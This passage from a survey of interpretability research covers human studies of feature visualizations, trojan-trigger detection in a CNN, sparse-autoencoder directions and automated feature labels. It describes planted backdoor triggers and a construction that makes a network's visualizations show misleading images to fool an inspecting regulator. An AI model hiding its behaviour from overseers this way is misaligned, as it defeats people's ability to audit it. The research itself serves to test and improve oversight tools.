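The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test images, but the natural objects worked on only 31% to 43%, so a person who found a natural-object trigger would have learned a tendency of the network, not a strict rule.

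The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a single method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at ten images and chose which of eight options the images most resembled. The options were pictures when the trigger was a patch or a style, and words when it was a natural object. The wrong options often resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

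Identifying a planted trigger differs from predicting a single unit's response because it concerns the output of the whole model, which a single unit may or may not affect. A person who identifies the fork has learned something about what the network will do with a new photograph. However, participants never made that prediction themselves. They judged resemblance, as in the matching task, and the researchers knew that the correct match was the trigger.

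### How the nine methods did

| Method | How it makes its images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Searches for a trigger that produces the wrong class, with penalties on its size | Among the worst |
| Inner neurons, wave-based | 2017 method, for ten neurons that push towards the wrong class | Among the worst |
| Output neuron, wave-based | 2017 method, for the wrong class itself | Among the worst |
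| Inner neurons, painted | As above, but a small network paints the image | Worse than the output neuron |
| Output neuron, painted | As above, for the wrong class itself | Among the best |
| Adversarial patch | Optimizes a patch that turns other photographs into the wrong class | In between |
| Feature-level patch, adjusted | Makes such a patch by adjusting the inner activations of an image generator | Among the best |
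| Feature-level patch, retrained | Retrains the generator to produce many such patches | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Looks for real image patches that the network treats like the synthetic ones | Among the best |

Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that the method used in the Tübingen studies (second and third rows) helped with these triggers. The same objective worked much better when a small network generated the image, so the restrictions a method places on its images matter a great deal. Images of the output neuron also worked better than images of inner neurons. The researchers suggest that a network usually recognizes a trigger through patterns across several neurons, and that many of the inner images showed things unrelated to the trigger.

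With the best single method, people answered only 49% of questions correctly. With eight options, the correction for guessing is *k* = (*p* − 1/8)/(1 − 1/8), which turns 49% into about 42%, equivalent to a score of 71% on a two-choice task. People did slightly better when shown all nine sets of images together than with any one set, but the difference was not significant. No method helped people find the style triggers.

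The design made the task easier than real debugging in several ways. Each method was told which wrong class to look for, which someone checking an unfamiliar network would not know. The researchers chose triggers that the public would recognize, and they note that planted rules tend to be unusually strong associations. They also suspect that the multiple-choice format produced some right answers by accident. TABOR's images for the style triggers looked like noise, but the noise may have resembled the right option more than the others. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the methods work, although the researchers are right that failing on twelve planted rules doesn't prove a tool useless.

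*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition held the following year on the same network. One team, Yun and colleagues, beat the 49% with an improved version of the retrained generator. Entrants also had to guess four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four. One was from Yun and colleagues, and the other was TextCAVs, which produced lists of words and no pictures. Both compared the altered network with a clean one, which someone checking a network from outside would often lack. Researchers who could use any means guessed the secret triggers, so these successes are not evidence about lay people.

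Another entry, Prototype Generation, illustrates why activation maximization can miss a planted rule. It found that maximizing the output for a class tended to show the class's ordinary features and obscure subtler ones such as the trigger. It changed the objective to reduce this tendency, but the tendency was still visible. The features that activate a unit most strongly may not be the ones a person needs to know about.

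### A network that shows the wrong picture

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Robert Geirhos, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose feature visualizations have nothing to do with how the units respond to photographs. They tested no participants, but the work is relevant to the human studies because it shows that an image can look clear and still be uninformative.

Their first construction takes a unit that responds to feathers and makes its visualization show a doughnut. It relies on the fact that an optimizer starts from noise and never produces anything close to a photograph. A small added classifier, *E*, can therefore tell the two apart, and it outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Let *F* be the activation of the feather unit, *D* that of a doughnut unit, and *k* a number larger than either. The new unit *A* adds two intermediate results:

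$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

For example, when *k* = 100, *D* = 20 and *F* = 30, a photograph makes *E* 1, so *B* is 0, *C* is 30, and the unit behaves like the feather unit. During optimization *E* is 0, so *B* is 20, *C* is 0, and the unit behaves like the doughnut unit. The only gradient then comes from the doughnut unit, so the optimization produces an image of a doughnut. By replacing the doughnut unit with a hand-made filter, the researchers could make a visualization show the *Mona Lisa*.

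They did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The classifier was right on 99.5% of held-out images. The second construction adds filters that stay inactive for every ordinary photograph and respond only to the much stronger activations that synthetic images cause, so it needs no classifier. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. A network trained to resist small perturbations could also be manipulated, though the inactive filters slightly reduced its accuracy.

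This manipulation has to be deliberate, and the researchers accept that it may be rare. Their example is a company that hides a model's behaviour from a regulator who inspects it with feature visualizations. An inspector who knew about a particular trick could detect it, and in the first construction the original doughnut and feather units still have correct images. Even so, these images can't serve as proof when the party who trained the network has a reason to deceive.

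### Ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens without tampering by comparing how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes photographs and synthetic images. They used output units because each is known to represent one class. For ten classes, they measured how similar each layer's activations were for a synthetic image and for photographs of the same class. They scaled the scores so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0.

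The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a synthetic image of a cat had about as much in common with photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane did. The similarity rose only in the last third. After a reviewer asked whether the images scored low merely because they look unusual, the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. The network still processed those photographs much more consistently than the synthetic images.

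The researchers' conclusion that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process photographs is reasonable for the images they tested, but it rests on one method, ten classes and one network. Similarity between activations also doesn't establish what a person can learn from an image. A line drawing of a cat might follow an unusual path through the network and still help a viewer correctly conclude that the unit responds to cats. The researchers also point out that an image can pass their check and still mislead. If a unit responds to grass and its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the network may process the image like a photograph, but the viewer will still draw the wrong conclusion. Prototype Generation, the competition entry, aims to produce images that follow more natural paths, but the competition did not test whether that is what makes an image useful to people.

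### What a maximum can guarantee

The theoretical part examines whether a better method could solve the problem, under assumptions that favour feature visualization. The user receives the exact images that activate a unit most and least, along with their activation values, and may use any rule to predict the unit's activation for a new image.

Suppose a unit's activation depends only on how much yellow an image contains, so its least activating image has no yellow and its most activating image is entirely yellow. One such unit might rise almost to its maximum at the first trace of yellow, while another stays near its minimum until almost the whole image is yellow. Both have the same two visualizations, but for a half-yellow image one is near its maximum and the other near its minimum. A user who predicts the activation from the visualizations will be badly wrong for at least one of the units.

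Geirhos and colleagues prove that for practically every function in the classes they consider, another function has identical visualizations, and the user's prediction for that other function is off by at least half the range of activations on some input. Always guessing the midpoint would do no worse. The classes include neural networks in general, trained neural networks, and functions that only rise as their inputs rise. The result also applies when the user has to predict only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Reliable prediction is possible only under strong assumptions, such as that the unit is a straight-line function of a single input.

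The theorem is a worst-case result. It counts errors on any possible grid of pixels, including images that no camera would produce, and assumes the user knows nothing about what trained units are usually like. A particular viewer can still read a particular unit correctly, which is how the researchers reconcile the theorem with the first laboratory study, where participants scored well above chance on a similar but easier question. But viewers can't know in advance whether their reading of a given unit is right. It is still an open theoretical question how often training produces units that viewers read correctly, and the human experiments are the best evidence so far. Participants scored lower on less extreme photographs, as one would expect if a unit's maximum only loosely constrains the rest of its behaviour.

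The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. The researchers tested this using the human scores for 84 InceptionV1 units from the nine-network study. Starting from photographs that already activated a unit strongly, they measured how sharply the direction of steepest increase turned during the first steps of optimization. Units with straighter paths tended to have higher human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and score. The relationship weakened over longer stretches of the path, and a second measure of straightness had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02), so the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

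The argument also applies to exemplars, since two units can share their ten highest-ranked photographs and differ on the rest. Exemplars pass the similarity check almost by definition because they are photographs, but they can be tampered with too. *Don't trust your eyes* cites work by Nanfack and colleagues (2024), who changed a network's exemplars without changing its feature visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always together with other methods such as exemplars. They warn that even this combination may not be reliable.

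## Learned directions instead of single units in vision models

The earlier experiments tested single units, which may be the wrong thing to explain if a network spreads its features over combinations of units. Several groups have since looked for better alternatives, and some have tested them with human subjects.

### Units with several meanings

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a unit that responds to both cats and cars. In the paper's drawing, other directions in the same layer separate horses, cars and cats. A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as one unit's activation minus another's. The table gives an example with invented numbers for a layer of only two units.

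| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat direction | Car direction | Horse direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The cat direction is unit 1 minus unit 2, and the horse direction is unit 2 minus unit 1. The car direction is the sum of both units minus 4. Negative results count as zero. Someone who studied unit 1's exemplars would see both cats and cars and struggle to say what the unit detects, while someone who studied the cat direction's exemplars would see only cats. The layer distinguishes all three kinds of photograph, but neither unit does so alone.

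This is superposition, with three features sharing two units. A photograph with both a cat and a horse would give 4 and 4, exactly like a car, so superposition works well only if the features that share units rarely occur together. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* distinguishes superposition from composition, in which one unit might stand for red and another for circles, so that a red circle activates both. People could still understand each unit separately under composition, but we would expect superposition to lead to low scores on single units.

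A layer has infinitely many directions, and an arbitrary one is no improvement on a single unit. *Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many visual concepts matched the units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, then repeated the count after randomly rotating the layer's axes. The count fell as the rotation grew. Single units are therefore a meaningful choice, and a method has to search for directions that improve on them.

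### How a method finds new directions

Methods that search for such directions are called dictionary methods, because they learn a set of directions from which they can rebuild any activation pattern in the layer. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. For an activation pattern *x*, it computes

$$z = \sigma\bigl(W_{enc}(x - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

The encoder weights *W_enc* turn *x* into a long list *z* with one number per learned direction, and *σ* sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder weights *W_dec* hold the directions, and *b* is a constant offset. Training adjusts the weights so that the rebuilt pattern *x̂* is close to *x*. In the example, the decoder could store (1, 0) for cats, (1, 1) for cars and (0, 1) for horses, and would rebuild the car photograph as 4 × (1, 1) = (4, 4).

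The list *z* is usually much longer than *x*. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, for instance, Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 7,680 directions on patterns of 768 numbers and let only 38 be active at a time. Researchers can rank photographs by how strongly they activate one direction and show people the highest-ranked ones, as they do for a unit.

Other dictionary methods use simpler mathematics. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One table holds the directions, and the other holds how much each direction contributes to each photograph's activations. K-means groups similar activation patterns and takes the centre of each group as a direction.

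These procedures make no reference to people, so whether people understand the directions is a separate question. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dictionary can be large, sparse and made of nearly independent directions without matching any concept a person would recognize.

### Neurons against learned directions

*Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct human comparison between single units and learned directions. The researchers reused the matching task on a ResNet-50, starting from the 80 units, spread over 43 layers, that the nine-network study had tested on that network. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to find ten directions. They kept the direction that was strongest in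 the most of these photographs, then ranked photographs by it to choose new references and queries.

The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of 393 who passed the checks. Each person saw either single neurons or learned directions and completed 40 trials. The scores in brackets are corrected for guessing.

| What participants saw | Single neurons | Learned directions |
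|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.8% (58%) | 83.5% (67%) |
| Photographs, with the weakly activating ones matched by class | 76.2% (52%) | 85.1% (70%) |
| Photographs combined with synthetic images | 74.1% (48%) | 80.0% (60%) |

People scored significantly higher with learned directions than with neurons in every experiment, though the first result was only just significant (p = .04). The gain of 5 to 9 points was moderate, partly because people already scored well with neurons. In a later comparison on VGG16, an older network, people scored 81.5% with learned directions and 77.1% with neurons. The revised paper appeared in a journal as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026).

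The advantage grew with depth in all three experiments. This fits the idea that deeper units mix more unrelated things, though the experiments did not measure the mixing.

### What the control for class rules out

Colin and colleagues ran the second experiment because participants could solve some trials by elimination, for example when the weakly activating references and one of the queries all showed monkeys. They therefore looked for weakly activating photographs from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones. When they found too few, they accepted broader categories, as many as three steps up in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general.

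With this control, scores for neurons in the last block of layers dropped sharply. The overall lead of learned directions grew from 5 to 9 points, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .13). Still, the result makes it unlikely that learned directions did better only because their trials were easier to solve by elimination. Colin and colleagues judge the control only partly successful because many trials relied on the broader categories.

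None of the study's experiments rules out the influence of visual similarity, because two photographs from the same class can still differ in colour, texture and layout. The researchers acknowledge this and call their measure "visual coherence", a loose proxy for interpretability. A dictionary method that splits a mixed set of photographs into consistent groups will almost necessarily raise such a score.

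The choice of direction matters too. In the invented example, the method would replace unit 1 with either the cat direction or the car direction. People would match photographs more easily but would still know nothing about the other half of the unit's behaviour. Colin and colleagues considered choosing one of the ten directions at random but feared that it might capture only noise. Their rule is reasonable for testing whether a clear pattern exists behind a neuron, but it does not test how well people could follow the neuron, or the layer, if they had to learn all the relevant directions.

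### A score validated on neurons and applied to directions

Klindt and colleagues compared neurons and learned directions a year earlier, without human participants. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between the five photographs that activate a direction most. They measured similarity mainly with LPIPS, which compares how an existing vision network processes two images.

They checked this measure against the human answers from the nine-network study. A program chose whichever query was more similar to its closest reference, and the researchers compared its choices with people's on the four main blocks of a ResNet-50. They measured agreement by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. The best value was 0.71, and the program matched people well only in the first two blocks. They therefore limited the rest of their analysis of image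 networks to the first block, in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

In that study, directions found by K-means scored higher than both single neurons and directions found by a sparse autoencoder. However, the human data covered only neurons. The claim that people would find the new directions clearer therefore depends on scores from a program that agreed moderately with people on a different kind of question. The study also covered only the earliest layers, where Colin and colleagues later found the smallest advantage for learned directions.

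Klindt and colleagues also repeated the analysis on untrained networks, and the K-means directions again beat the neurons. This complicates the case for superposition, because an untrained network has learned no features to superimpose. Some of the advantage must therefore come from the method and the photographs.

### Ratings, clicks and descriptions

Later human studies turned to vision transformers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 people from outside the field judged whether visualizations were interpretable (yes, maybe or no), without knowing whether each one showed a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder direction. Both groups rated the learned directions significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some directions seemed to respond to things like the narrow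 space between two objects. The researchers found that directions in early layers, which look meaningless in the whole image, make sense when the display also shows the small patch that activates them most. One such direction responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid the transformer uses to divide the image.

These results extend the advantage to transformers and early layers, but they measure how clear people found a display, which can differ from how well they understood it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants described directions from six transformers in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but their descriptions of its directions agreed with one another least.

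In the study's other task, participants clicked where they thought a direction would activate. A score of 50 meant a spot with average activation, and 100 meant the most strongly activating spot. The median score was 86 for an ordinary classifier and between 71 and 80 for four newer and more broadly capable models of the same size. This bears on a question the nine-network study left open, whether larger networks are easier to understand through combinations of units. Colin and colleagues explained such combinations and found no gain from newer models, although they tested only each model's final layer and included no single neurons for comparison.

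### Ordinary photographs

In their 2024 experiments, Colin and colleagues drew the strongly activating references from the top 150 photographs for each unit or direction, so the results give little evidence about the rest of its activation range. Klindt and colleagues tested less extreme photographs, but only with their program. Its accuracy fell for both neurons and directions as the activations became more moderate, but stayed higher for directions throughout. The gap was largest when the program judged similarity by colour alone.

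The clicking study comes closer to ordinary use. The researchers drew one photograph at random from each of 559 categories and selected the three directions that mattered most to the model's prediction for it, which gave 1,677 trials per model. If these photographs were also the new images in the trials, as seems likely from the trial count, participants were judging directions in photographs that need not rank near the top by activation. But participants always knew that the direction was present somewhere in the photograph, so they never had to decide whether it would activate at all.

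Chiaburu and colleagues did include that decision in a very small study, but their main aim was an automated score. A program cuts each photograph into 16 squares and captions each one. A language model uses the captions and activations from five strongly activating photographs to describe what the direction detects. It then predicts the activation of each square in ten more photographs, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

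To check the score, they gave people the same task with pictures instead of captions. Sixteen of 21 participants gave usable answers about two directions, one that responds to tree branches and one that responds to water. Most people named both correctly. Predicting the squares was harder, with average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 photographs, the language model's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62, but the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The paper goes too far in saying that the user study confirms that the score tracks human understanding, because two easy directions can't establish this in general.

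Six further photographs did not activate the direction at all. Only seven of the 16 participants marked all or nearly all of these correctly, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions beforehand. The finding is tentative, but these photographs matter because a sparse direction is inactive on most inputs. Someone who describes a direction with the right word may still expect it to activate too often.

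In the automated comparison, neither the sparse-autoencoder directions nor the model's raw dimensions were clearly better. In a version of DINOv2, the learned directions scored higher on the caption test in the last layer (0.35 against 0.28) and about the same in an early one. The raw dimensions scored higher in every layer tested on a measure of how alike the top photographs look. The comparison in the earlier layers is also less reliable, because the researchers had to leave out most of the raw dimensions, for which the language model's predictions and the actual activations were both zero throughout. They conclude that no single automated measure is enough to show that vision directions are interpretable.

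### Interventions

None of these experiments asked people to predict the effect of a change. The clicking task comes closest, because the method that located each direction in a photograph hides random parts of the image and records how the activation changes. A participant who clicks in the right place has therefore found a region that affects the direction's activation, but has not had to choose between a cause and something that usually accompanies it, as participants in the occlusion experiments did.

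In a 2024 study, Colin and colleagues set the activation of each neuron or learned direction to zero and measured how far the network's score for an image fell. Removing a learned direction lowered the score significantly more than removing a neuron, except in the first block of layers, and the difference grew with depth. The revised paper claims only that learned directions matter at least as much as neurons. So the directions that people matched more easily also influence the network's decisions, but the study did not test whether people who recognize a direction can predict which decision will change when it is removed.

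## Written descriptions of language-model features

In the vision studies, participants had to work out from photographs what a unit or direction responds to. Language-model features usually come with a written description, such as "legal terms and court case references". Researchers can run the same kind of test by replacing the reference images with this description and the query images with new texts, then checking whether people can predict when the feature will be active. Many researchers also steer models by raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs to change what it writes, and they rely on the same description to predict the effect.

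### From activating texts to a label

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron or sparse-autoencoder direction has a separate activation on every token. To label a neuron or direction, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and select passages that activate it. A person or a second language model reads these passages and writes a short description. A reader who sees only the description then predicts the activations on passages that weren't used to write it. The description is scored by how closely the predicted activations match the actual ones.

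In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated all of these steps. GPT-4 wrote a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and served as the reader. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting. One likely reason for the low scores is that a short description can't cover a neuron with several meanings.

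*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the same procedure to sparse-autoencoder directions in small language models. The paper lists GPT-4's descriptions of the first five directions in one dictionary. The dictionary's order is arbitrary, so nobody chose these five for their clarity. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and the legal one quoted above scored 0.19. The vaguest, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, meaning that predictions based on it had a slight negative correlation with the actual activations.

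An autoencoder can have millions of directions, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes as infeasible to label by hand. The paper presents an open pipeline that uses language models to write and evaluate the descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, estimates that its pipeline can label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, or for $8,500 if a better model writes the descriptions. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. People seldom check individual labels produced at these prices.

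### Scoring one label

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 model that is labelled "references to coffee" but responds to the letters "coff". As an invented example, suppose a reader receives this label and 20 new texts, ten of which activate the feature. Seven of those ten mention coffee and three mention coffins. Of the other ten, two describe an espresso without using the word "coffee", and eight have nothing to do with coffee or coffins.

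| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader predicts "active" | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Reader predicts "inactive" | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The reader is right on 15 of 20 texts, or 75%, which becomes 50% after correcting for guessing. Precision, the share of "active" predictions that are correct, is 7 out of 9, or 78%. Recall, the share of activating texts that the reader labels "active", is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The correlation between predictions and activations, with "active" coded as 1 and "inactive" as 0, is 0.50.

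All of these figures depend on the choice of texts. If the test had contained no coffins and no espressos, the reader would have been right every time and the label would have looked perfect. In a random sample of text, a feature might be active in only one text out of 1,000, and someone who always answered "inactive" would then be right 99.9% of the time without reading the label.

Testers therefore deliberately include texts that activate the feature, and which texts they choose matters as much as the choice of query photographs did in the vision studies. OpenAI's scoring method mixed the passages that activate a neuron most with random ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that for a rarely active feature, this mainly tests whether the reader can tell large activations from zero.

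Even a correct label can lead to poor predictions. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. They wrote a simple program that estimates whether text looks like base64. Its output had a correlation of only 0.38 with the feature's activation, although random examples showed that the feature was quite specific to base64. The researchers mostly attribute the low correlation to the program being too broad. For instance, it also accepted strings made only of digits and the letters A to F, which activate a different feature. A person who knew only the label "base64" could easily make the same mistake.

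### Ratings and labels from people

*Towards Monosemanticity* contains the best-known human evaluation of language-model features. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 directions on a one-layer transformer. They excluded 168 directions that were never active and 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, then scored a sample of directions and neurons under blinded conditions.

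Jermyn formed a hypothesis about what each feature or neuron responds to and scored it on a rubric. The rubric covered his confidence in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the activating texts and the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next. To avoid judging features only by their strongest examples, the researchers divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from these. Jermyn scored the intervals separately, 412 in total from 162 features and neurons.

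The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about what it represented. The median activation interval for the learned features scored 12. The researchers considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8, a threshold they call very subjective. Intervals with higher activations fitted the hypotheses better than those with lower activations.

Such a large difference is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, and the sampling was better than in most of the vision experiments, which tested only extreme photographs. But the scores are the judgement of one person, Jermyn, who was an author of the paper. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since someone who sees a jumble of unrelated texts can guess that they belong to a neuron. More importantly, Jermyn judged whether examples fitted a hypothesis and did not predict activations he hadn't seen, so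 his scores can't be compared with the percentages from the forced-choice experiments.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who developed OpenAI's automated method, hired contractors to write and evaluate descriptions of neurons. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than the human ones. Cunningham and colleagues read the same work as showing that GPT-4 came very close to the average quality of human descriptions, which is compatible with OpenAI's report if the gap was small. EleutherAI likewise reports that language models and people arrive at similar descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features.

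These comparisons test who writes the better label. If GPT-4 scores both labels, as in OpenAI's automated method, the result shows which one is more useful to GPT-4. A person might understand a loosely worded description better than GPT-4 does, or might not understand a precise but technical one.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) returns to human raters, noting that earlier human studies asked only whether a description matched the inputs that activate a neuron most. Its method estimates how well the description fits the neuron's activations more generally, while aiming to limit the cost and noise of crowd workers' answers. This corrects the main weakness of asking people about top examples, but the raters still judge how well descriptions fit activations and don't predict what happens when someone changes those activations.

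### Language models as readers

Bricken and colleagues also tested their features automatically. Claude wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict the feature's activations on 540 new tokens from 60 short examples. Half of the examples came from across the feature's activation range, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for including so many activating texts. They scored the predictions by their rank correlation with the actual activations. Claude's predictions were significantly better for learned directions than for neurons, which agrees with Jermyn's ratings.

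Cunningham and colleagues used the same procedure to compare 150 directions from each of several methods, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions. The sparse autoencoder's directions scored far higher than the model's original dimensions, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 one of the decompositions scored about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder scored hardly any better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them.

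Automated scores can be high for reasons that have little to do with what a model has learned. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model and fitted an autoencoder to the result. Many of its features still responded to single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites recent work in which trained and randomized models had similar average scores in several settings. The untrained networks in Klindt and colleagues' vision study raised the same doubt.

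*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) strongly criticized the labels themselves within months of OpenAI's release. It takes a description to mean that a neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and only on those. The description in the coffee example fails this standard because the neuron is active on the three coffin texts and inactive on the two espresso texts. Among GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, even those with the highest confidence had high error rates. The researchers also intervened on the neurons to test whether they carry the described concepts through the model's computation, and found little or no such causal effect.

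Someone who uses a description to predict a feature's activation on a new text needs to know how often the description is wrong, and a correlation computed mostly from the feature's strongest examples doesn't measure that. The "all and only" standard is arguably too strict for a sentence of a few words, since a description with many exceptions may still be useful. The test also covered single neurons, which are harder to describe than learned directions.

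Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a scale for this kind of evidence. They consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it allows correct predictions on unseen texts of both kinds. Stronger support requires difficult counterexamples and a label that distinguishes its feature from similar ones. Ronge and colleagues ran a small test of whether labels distinguish similar features. They used five features from one layer of Llama 3.1 with slightly different labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "mentions of coffee and related terms". For each label, they chose ten words or phrases that should suit that feature best. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own list, but only two were.

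Other labels in the same study were wrong in ways that a test on top examples might miss. A feature labelled as mentions of climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens. Another, labelled as wine and coffee, was active after phrases like "cup of" and responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone. The researchers chose these examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so the study doesn't show how common such labels are. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small language model, wrote the labels, and a better labeller might have avoided some of the errors.

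### Does the label predict what steering does?

All of the scores so far concern what activates a feature, and they don't measure how the feature affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "full stops" would predict its activations perfectly in either case, but changing its activation would have different effects.

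In an early study, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude each feature's description and asked whether the feature makes particular tokens more likely to come next. The correct answer was yes for half of the tokens. Claude was right on 74% of them for learned directions and 58% for neurons, or 48% and 16% after correction for guessing. When the researchers fixed a feature at a high value and let the model write, the text also matched the description. But this model had only one layer, and its features acted almost directly on the choice of the next word. The results may not hold in larger models, where many later layers can transform a feature's effect before it reaches the output.

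Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested the connection in three larger models. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders of five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each a score for interpretability and another for steering. For the first, a language model described a feature and predicted which new texts would activate it, and the score was the share of correct predictions. To steer, the researchers added a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation pattern:

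$$x^{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

Here *v_f* is the direction, *m_f* sets the scale (for example, the feature's highest activation) and *α* is a steering strength that the researchers choose. Another language model then gave the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is low if any rating is low and zero if any rating is zero.

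Interpretability and steering scores were weakly related, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that if one picks two of the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared among the densest. Steering was poor overall, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2.

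The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. Interpretability had no clear correlation with the size of the improvement (−0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07), and Wang and colleagues conclude that it is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with how well the selected features steer. The percentage gain tends to be larger for an autoencoder that steered badly beforehand, and the less interpretable autoencoders tended to steer worse.

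The analysis also compares whole autoencoders, so it can't show whether an accurately described feature is more likely to steer the model as its description suggests. An autoencoder could average high scores on both measures even if its accurately described features were not the ones that steered well.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why a feature can track a behaviour without affecting it. Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs. Suppose two features are always active together on ordinary texts, but the model uses only the second to produce its answer. The first feature's activation then tracks the answer perfectly, but steering it doesn't change the answer. Guo, Li and Chen prove more generally that when an intervention pushes activations in a direction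 the observed texts don't cover, the observed data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

Researchers compared two ways to predict the effect of an intervention in four language models, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. The first, a linear probe, uses the observed relationship between a feature's activation and the model's output. The second uses the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. They then set single features to zero and measured how the probability of the answer changed. The gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%.

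The probe's figures are below 50% partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe looked only at the last token of each text, so it predicted no change for the many features that were active only earlier. It therefore often failed to predict a direction, rather than predicting the wrong one. When the researchers steered a feature at five times its highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features.

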